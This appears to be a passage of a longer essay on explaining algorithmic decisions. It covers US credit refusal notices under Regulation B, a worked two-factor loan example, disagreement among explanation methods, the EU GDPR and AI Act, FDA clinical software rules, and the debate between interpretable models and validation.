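The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives rejected applicants a right to reasons, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

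The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds a requirement close to faithfulness. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one that seems to have little to do with creditworthiness, such as the age of the applicant's car. A refusal letter could therefore in principle reveal a shortcut. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

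Regulation B makes no exception for complex models, as the CFPB used to spell out in a 2022 circular. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, lenders had to give precise reasons even if their model was too complex for them to identify those reasons. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* added that ticking reasons on the bureau's sample form was enough only if they were specific and were the principal reasons.

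The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents (Federal Register, 2025). It wanted to reduce compliance costs and was cutting back its enforcement. It said that some of its guidance had gone beyond the law, but it did not single out these circulars, and it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". A lender that uses a neural network still has to give accurate reasons, but the bureau's old guidance on complex models no longer applies.

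Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" in May 2026. This may be a mix-up, because the number, month and content are very similar to those of the 2022 circular.

Regulation B changed in July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new version eliminates the "effects test", under which a practice could be illegal because it harmed one group more than others, even if the lender didn't intend to. The three changes Cooley lists don't affect the duty to give reasons, but they remove one legal incentive for lenders to check whether their models use a stand-in for race or sex.

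The explanation is for the applicant, who can use it to correct a mistake or improve a later application. A regulator or court may later find the reasons inaccurate, but the lender doesn't have to show that they are accurate before sending the letter.

### One refusal with two possible main reasons

Even a very simple model can leave room for choice about the main reason. Suppose a lender calculates

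score = income in thousands − debt ratio,

where the debt ratio is the applicant's yearly debt payments as a percentage of income. The lender approves scores of 10 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt ratio of 50 scores −20, so the lender refuses.

To say which factor mattered more, the lender needs a baseline. The CFPB accepts the average of all applicants or the average of those who scored at or just above the pass mark. It also accepts any method that gives substantially similar results to either. The averages in this table are made up.

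| Baseline | Average income | Average debt ratio | Points lost on income | Points lost on debt | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 60 | 40 | 30 | 10 | Income |
| Applicants who just passed | 35 | 25 | 5 | 25 | Debt |

Both calculations are correct. The total points lost are 40 in the first row and 30 in the second because the baselines score 20 and 10. A faithful letter could therefore give either income or debt as the main reason. With only two factors, the applicant would probably see both. But the CFPB considers listing more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant, so if the score used 20 factors, the choice of baseline could determine which ones the letter listed.

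The applicant may care more about how to get the loan than about which reason comes first. They need 30 more points whichever baseline the lender uses. Either a debt ratio of 20 or an income of 40,000 with a debt ratio of 30 would be enough. If only the income figure changed, it would have to rise to 60,000. In practice, though, a raise would also lower the debt ratio. The applicant pays 15,000 a year on debts, so an income of about 44,000 would lower the ratio to 34 and raise the score to 10.

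In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) point out that a person may not be able to change one input without changing others. The lender also has to choose which of many possible changes to mention, and may not know which would be easiest for the applicant.

### When explanation methods disagree

The loan example used one method with two baselines. With a complex model, different methods, such as LIME, SHAP and plain gradients, can also give conflicting explanations.

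Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. One of their measures, feature agreement, is

(number of features that appear in both top-k lists) / k.

In the loan example, the two explanations have an agreement of 0 if k is 1, because one ranks income first and the other ranks debt first. If k is 2, their agreement is 1, although the order still differs. The team found that popular methods often disagreed on tables, text and images. They also interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had encountered such disagreements at work. Many had no principled way to resolve them and relied on rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method.

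When two methods give different explanations, a lender can choose the one that suits it. The disagreement doesn't prove that either is false, because the methods may measure different things. Regulators could limit the lender's choice by requiring it to fix and disclose its method and baseline before it uses the model. But even when SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree, they can mislead an applicant about the effect of a raise, because the impossibility theorem covers both.

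### The EU's right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to access data about themselves. If a decision is fully automated and affects them significantly, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this was a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the EU confirmed that it is in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

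The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract that cost €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had found that CK was not creditworthy, but the information the firm gave CK, including a score, suggested very good credit. The firm said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, which did not explain the refusal.

The Court ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a list of every step would not be enough, because it would be neither concise nor easy to understand. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. In the loan example, the lender could tell the applicant which incomes and debt ratios would have led to approval, without choosing a baseline.

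The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, but the person affected may be unable to check whether it is. The Austrian court had asked whether the information must be detailed enough for CK to verify it. Its expert had recommended disclosing the formula, CK's value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated with the same rule over the six months before and after CK's. The Court of Justice required none of this. CK could see that the explanation contradicted the decision, but a false explanation that fitted the decision would have been much harder to spot.

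An authority or court is better able to check. If a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access in such cases, but the Court ruled that a blanket exclusion is not allowed. Supervisory authorities can also demand all the information they need for their work. An authority could therefore test an explanation against the model, but the ruling doesn't require it to.

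The GDPR right serves the person affected, mainly by helping them contest the decision. It applies only to fully automated decisions. However, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.

### The AI Act and human oversight

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Three of its articles concern explanations:

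- **Article 13** requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its accuracy and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output.
- **Article 14** requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, and override or stop it.
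- **Article 86** gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly harms them, and of the main elements of that decision. It can apply even if a person made the final decision.

Articles 13 and 14 mainly help the operator, and Article 86 helps the person affected. Regulators benefit indirectly because developers must document how they meet the requirements.

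The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the date when Articles 13 and 14 apply to credit models from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education and law enforcement among the other areas with this delay. The articles will apply to AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

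Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its start date was the general one in *Article 113*, 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so it is unclear whether a rejected loan applicant could rely on it before December 2027. The GDPR right already applies to fully automated refusals.

The AI Act doesn't set a test for whether explanations are faithful. Developers must show that their systems meet the requirements on transparency and oversight, and for credit models they can do this through an internal assessment. A developer could supply a clear heat map or ranking of factors without running a planted-flaw test to check whether it reflects what the model uses.

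Human oversight is a weak safeguard if overseers can't recognise a fault. In the hospital experiment, showing clinicians heat maps that exposed a biased model did not significantly reduce the harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. Such policies can make a flawed system look acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes to front-line staff. Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using it and provide evidence that the planned oversight works.

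The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Explanations can't give overseers that authority, which the advisory group for the British exam grades lacked. But the Omnibus also weakened a broader duty on training. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, organisations no longer have to ensure that staff have sufficient AI literacy, only to support its development.

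### Clinical software in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, however, some software that supports clinical decisions has not counted as a device. It must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
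3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by telling clinicians in plain language what the software is for, what patient information it needs, how its algorithm works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in validation. Most of this information describes the software in general, and developers don't have to show by testing that its explanation of an individual recommendation is faithful.

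The exemption gives developers an incentive to present convincing explanations, even misleading ones. Clinicians may then believe they have reviewed the basis for a recommendation when they have only seen a plausible explanation. Software that qualifies doesn't need FDA review before it goes on sale, so a misleading explanation could help a product avoid the checks that might have exposed it. A program that recommends treatments from a patient's written records might qualify, but the biased pneumonia models in the hospital experiment could not have, because they analysed X-rays.

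For AI devices that the FDA reviews, evidence of performance matters more than explanations. In 2024 the agency published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* with the Canadian and British regulators. Under these non-binding principles, developers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. A device can therefore reach the market without any account of how it produces an individual output.

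### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2019) argues against using post hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A separate explanation can't be completely faithful to the model, because a completely faithful one could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants is wrong about the other 10%, and readers can't tell which applicants those are. Rudin proposes that organisations not deploy a black box for such decisions when an interpretable model performs as well.

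Rudin disputes the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate. Her main counterexample is a list of three short rules about age, sex and past offences, which predicted whether defendants would reoffend about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used for this purpose. A defendant can check the rules for mistakes, but the company that sells COMPAS keeps its formula secret.

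Later evidence mostly supports Rudin for tabular data. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven readable models with seven standard machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. The explainable boosting machines in the stroke audits, which resemble these readable models, were about as accurate as the neural networks.

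*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) shows how a readable model can expose a dangerous pattern. The model predicted the risk of death from pneumonia slightly better than a random forest, a less readable model made of many decision trees (AUC of about 0.86 against 0.85). One of its terms lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma. These patients had in fact died less often, because hospitals had treated them more intensively, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have put them in danger. Because doctors could see the term, they could remove it.

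Inherently interpretable models are harder to build for images and text. One pixel means little by itself, so a readable formula over pixels would not help. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) built an image classifier that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, and its accuracy was within a few percentage points of that of ordinary networks. But Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that parts the network scored as similar could look very different to a person. No inherently interpretable language model yet comes close to the leading ones in ability.

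A small loss of accuracy can also matter, because one percentage point means 100 more mistakes for every 10,000 patients. A hospital would have to weigh those mistakes against the harm from flaws that only the readable model would reveal, which is hard to estimate in advance.

Readable models don't guarantee good oversight either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's formula were better at predicting its outputs but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. This weakens the claim that readability protects individual users, but there is still a case for having an expert inspect the formula before deployment, which is how the asthma problem came to light.

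Another limit, as the loan example shows, is that even a two-term formula doesn't determine which reason is the main one. But an applicant who has the formula can calculate the effect of any change without relying on the lender's choice of baseline.

### Validation instead of explanation in medicine

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor about an individual patient. A heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing what the model detected there, and the doctor may assume that the model found what a doctor would look for. They recommend thorough testing instead, including on patients from other hospitals, and caution against requiring clinical AI to be explainable.

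In medicine, evidence that a treatment helps patients can justify using it even if its mechanism is unknown. London (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked.

Outside testers can find a model's failures without an explanation of the model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis model on about 27,700 patients at a Michigan hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63, although the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and it missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

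Validation can also miss failures, because a good average can hide poor results for a small group. Suppose a model is right for only 50% of a group that makes up 5% of patients, and for 92% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is still about 90%. In a study of 1,000 patients, 50 would belong to that group, and the model would be wrong about 25 of them instead of the 4 expected at 92% accuracy. Researchers would easily notice the difference, but only if they thought to check that group separately.

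They also need the data. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) reviewed public FDA documents for 692 AI devices in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the studies, and 81.6% did not report their age. Readers of documents that omit age could not have found a fault like the one in the pneumonia model that relied on age. Because developers often leave these details out when they report validation, a hospital can't assume that an approved device works for all its patients.

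### Explanations for debugging and contesting decisions

Defenders of post hoc explanations often have narrower uses in mind than reassuring a doctor, such as helping developers look for faults or helping people challenge decisions. Ghassemi and colleagues accept the first use, so the two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest.

There is good evidence that explanations can give developers ideas about what to test. The padding shortcut found with SpRAy is one example. In another, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) examined AI systems that classify skin lesions. They generated altered images that changed the classifiers' answers and asked dermatologists to describe the differences. The classifiers responded to a lesion's pigmentation, as a dermatologist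 would, but also to the surrounding skin texture and the colour balance of the photograph. Developers can test suspicions like these directly and discard those that are wrong.

Lenders have less chance to discard a bad explanation, because they have to send one to every rejected applicant. FinRegLab, a US research organisation, and researchers from Stanford tested tools from seven companies in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). Some tools could reliably identify features that mattered to a credit model's decisions, but none did best on every task, so a lender would still need to test its chosen tool on its own model.

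*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2018) recommends giving people counterfactuals. These can help someone understand a decision, contest it or change their circumstances, and a company can provide them without disclosing its whole model. The Austrian case supports the argument that people need some right to an explanation, since CK could challenge Dun & Bradstreet's account only because the law had forced the firm to give one.

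The supplier of a model can manipulate the explanations that come with it, so those explanations need an independent check. A counterfactual is easier to check than a ranking of reasons. If a lender says that an income of 40 and a debt ratio of 30 would have led to approval, an authority with access to the deployed model can enter those figures and see whether it approves the loan.
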